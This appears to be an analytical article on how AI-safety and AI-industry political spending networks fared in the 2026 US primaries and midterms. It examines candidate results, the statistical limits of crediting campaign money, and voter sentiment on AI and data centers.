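In hindsight, the primary was a poor use of Public First's money. The $15 million was almost twice what it spent on all the Republicans it backed, and the seat went to a Democrat who favored AI safety anyway. But without Public First's support, Bores, an author of the country's best-known AI safety laws, would have faced $8 million in attacks with no help, and other legislators would probably have been less willing to write such laws.

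The race provides little evidence about working with both parties, because only Democrats were running. The other Democratic primary where Public First spent heavily was in North Carolina. It spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, and she beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger.

Leading the Future won more of its early primaries, but some of those wins were easy. In Texas, two of its candidates, Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, won the majorities they needed to avoid runoffs in March. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that their races were never close, although the network had spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Steinmann. The network also backed Jesse Jackson Jr. for a House seat in Illinois, but he lost.

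### How did Public First's candidates do in November?

Both networks spent much less on the general election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most races. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Most of the November results are therefore for candidates the networks had helped months earlier.

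The table shows candidates with confirmed results.

| Candidate | Public First's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (Democrat, New York) | $15.03 million | Lost the primary |
| Scott Wiener (Democrat, California) | $3 million, given to a committee that supported him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) | $1.62 million | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (Democrat, Colorado) | $599,445 against his opponent | Won |
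| Bob Brooks (Democrat, Pennsylvania) | $263,250 | Won |
| Scott Singer (Republican, Florida) | $857,426, plus $740,265 against a primary rival | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (Republican, Nebraska) | $262,625, for the primary | Won |

Wiener and Rutinel are the most useful winners for the safety side, because each helped write a major state AI law.

Most of the Republican money went to six other candidates: Carlos De La Cruz ($1.49 million), and Celeste Maloy, Rhett Marques, Alexandra Mealer, Kevin Hern and John Cowan (between $759,000 and $999,000 each). According to UA.News, several Republicans backed by Public First lost, and the network did better with Democrats.

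NDTV Profit doesn't break down the ten wins by party, but the total suggests that Ricketts was not the only Republican winner. The table and the list above name five Democrats and eight Republicans. The filings add two more Democrats, Brian Poindexter and Colin Allred, which makes 15 of the 17 candidates. Suppose that all the Democrats except Bores won, along with both of the unnamed candidates. With Ricketts, that makes nine, so at least one more Republican must have won. (This assumes that the 17 include everyone in the filings.)

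### Does this show that backing Republicans fails?

To judge whether money helped a candidate, one has to estimate how the candidate would have done without it. A simple estimate adds the national swing to the district's last presidential result. For example, if Trump won a district by eight points and the country then moves ten points toward the Democrats, an ordinary Republican should lose by two. A Republican who loses by only half a point has done better than expected, despite losing. In a district that Harris won by five, a Democrat who wins by 12 has done three points worse than expected, despite winning.

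Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but Republican senator Darline Graham lost there to Democrat Annie Andrews in 2026. Graham received 46.5 percent of the vote, so she lost by at most seven points, a swing of 18 to 25 points toward the Democrats from the presidential race. Leading the Future's Republican committee and a closely linked super PAC had spent $4.8 million on Graham, more than the industry spent on any other competitive general election. Since that wasn't enough to save her, the much smaller sums that Public First spent on its Republicans, mostly in primaries, were unlikely to save them in closer seats.

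Singer's race in Florida shows how a simple count of wins and losses can mislead. Public First, the safety network, helped him win the Republican nomination, partly by spending against his rival Daniel Franzese. In November Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, whom the industry's network, Leading the Future, had supported in the primaries with more than $300,000. That counts as a win for the industry, but Moskowitz was an incumbent running in a very good year for Democrats. Public First also got the nominee it wanted, which was the purpose of its primary spending.

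Ricketts's victory is equally weak evidence in the other direction. Transformer lists nearly all of Public First's spending for him under February 10, nine months before the general election. In November he faced Dan Osborn, an independent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times as much as Public First spent on Ricketts.

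The Democratic wins deserve the same skepticism. Rutinel ran against a sitting Republican, Gabe Evans, in a year when the national mood favored Democratic challengers. Wiener ran in San Francisco, where Republicans don't win. Public First's money may have helped him against other Democrats, but not against Republicans.

A better way to isolate the effect of safety money is to compare the Republicans backed by Public First with those backed by Leading the Future, the industry's network. Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. According to Stan, Fortune's tally of the closest races found that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Because the networks disagree about regulation, the losses probably had more to do with the candidates' party than with which network backed them. Both networks backed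 Hern, a Republican, in Oklahoma's Senate race. Transformer lists $808,341 for him from Public First and $473,518 from Leading the Future.

Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 were elected, or 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First. But Leading the Future spread its money widely and gave much of it to candidates in safe seats, and a network can raise its success rate by backing people who would have won anyway. White found the same pattern in the record of Fairshake, the crypto network, which boasted of winning 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, but only ten of the 18 that were competitive.

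A full analysis would compare each candidate's margin with the margin predicted from the district and the national swing, but even that probably wouldn't show whether the money helped. Suppose House candidates typically finish five points above or below the prediction because of scandals, strong opponents and other local causes. The average for eight Republicans would then vary by nearly two points through chance alone, so only an effect of about 3.5 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Public First spent about $1 million per Republican, mostly long before November, and few political scientists would expect that to have so large an effect. The results are compatible with the money having helped its Republicans slightly, hurt them slightly or made no difference.

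Besides winning seats, a network that backs Republicans wants some of them to support AI rules once in Congress, and election results can't show whether they will. Maloy, for instance, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, but Public First presumably chose her because she already cared about the subject, so it would be wrong to credit the bill to the money. A fairer test would compare the Republicans it helped with others from similar districts and check whether they changed their positions after receiving the support.

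Leading the Future's support has not guaranteed loyalty from the candidates it backed. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, and he then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, said after the election that he wanted federal guardrails because AI "could also destroy our kids".

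### Did the attacks on industry-backed candidates work?

Guardrails Alliance's record looks better. On October 7, it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). The candidates were Flint in Montana, the Republican Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Flint and Gomez lost.

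Flint's defeat has the same explanation as the other Republican losses, and the timing makes it even weaker evidence that the attacks worked. Guardrails Alliance chose its targets less than four weeks before the election, when it was already clear which Republicans were likely to lose. If a group attacks five candidates who each already have an 80 percent chance of losing, there is about a one in three chance that all five will lose even if its advertisements have no effect.

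The swing toward Democrats can't explain why Gomez lost, because he was a Democrat and his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, is a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance also spent $300,000 supporting her. The race is therefore better evidence that attacks on AI money can work, at least among voters on the left. But she may have won for other reasons, such as frustration with established Democrats, and one race isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

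The attack also helped replace a Democrat with someone further to the left. That is no problem for a group that only wants to punish candidates for taking the industry's money. But a safety group that needs Republican votes in Congress might hesitate to use the same method, because helping elect a socialist would give Republicans a new reason to avoid the group.

### What did voters say about AI and data centers?

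In exit polling, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports.

The 56 percent figure is easy to overstate. The question combined AI with data centers, so a voter who worried only about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared human extinction. It also didn't ask people to choose among issues, and voters can have several major factors. Many of them would have voted for the same party regardless. The Argument's spring poll asked for people's top two issues, and only 6 percent named AI. The Hugging Face attack and the dispute over data centers may have made AI more important to voters since then, but probably not enough to explain the gap between the two polls.

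Voters were clearer about data centers themselves. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. These measures are not a random sample of the country, since a town is more likely to hold a vote if many residents already object to a project. Still, the industry lost nearly every vote, and politicians noticed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

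Democrats took advantage of this opposition. Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, also campaigned on voters' unease about data centers. Miller and colleagues count AI among the reasons for Democratic gains, but they also mention a national climate that was strongly unfavorable to Republicans. Because Democrats did well nearly everywhere, measuring how much the issue helped them would require comparing similar districts with and without a data center dispute.

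For AI safety, the backlash is useful but may not last. A politician who won by opposing a data center has made voters a promise about land, water and power, not about testing whether models could help people make biological weapons. If developers offered to pay for the electricity and built somewhere else, many of these voters might be satisfied, even though the models would be just as dangerous. Some politicians did connect the issue to severe risks. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, talked about technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

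### What the networks and parties have said since

Both networks claimed success. Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and expects AI safety to be a test for politicians of both parties in 2028. His network's Republican losses fit this description poorly, though his claim is more about the industry's defeat than his own candidates.

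Leading the Future said it plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and advised anyone serious about passing it to build a broad coalition. His remark was partly a taunt, since he mentioned "failed" candidates, but it also reflected an advantage for the industry, which needs fewer allies than its opponents do because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks the threat of money has lost much of its force and that members of Congress will fear angry voters more than the industry's advertisements.

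Guardrails Alliance said it would continue to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. Conway has started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

Leading Democrats sound eager to confront the industry. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the new House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Foushee was more specific and called for federal standards and transparency for generative AI.

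Public hostility to technology money could become awkward for Public First, whose donors include a billionaire who runs an AI company. Voters who dislike such money may not care which side of the regulation debate it comes from, and a Democrat who campaigns against AI billionaires in 2028 might not want the group's help.

Republicans have not settled on a response. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, said that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Another Republican strategist who works with technology groups complained that the party had explained poorly how its policies would help ordinary people. Some Republicans may decide that they need stricter AI rules of their own, as Donalds did, while others may decide that they only need a better message. Those who want stricter rules will have to weigh Public First's help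 against a poor score from the group that Sacks supports, and Trump will still be president when they run again in 2028.
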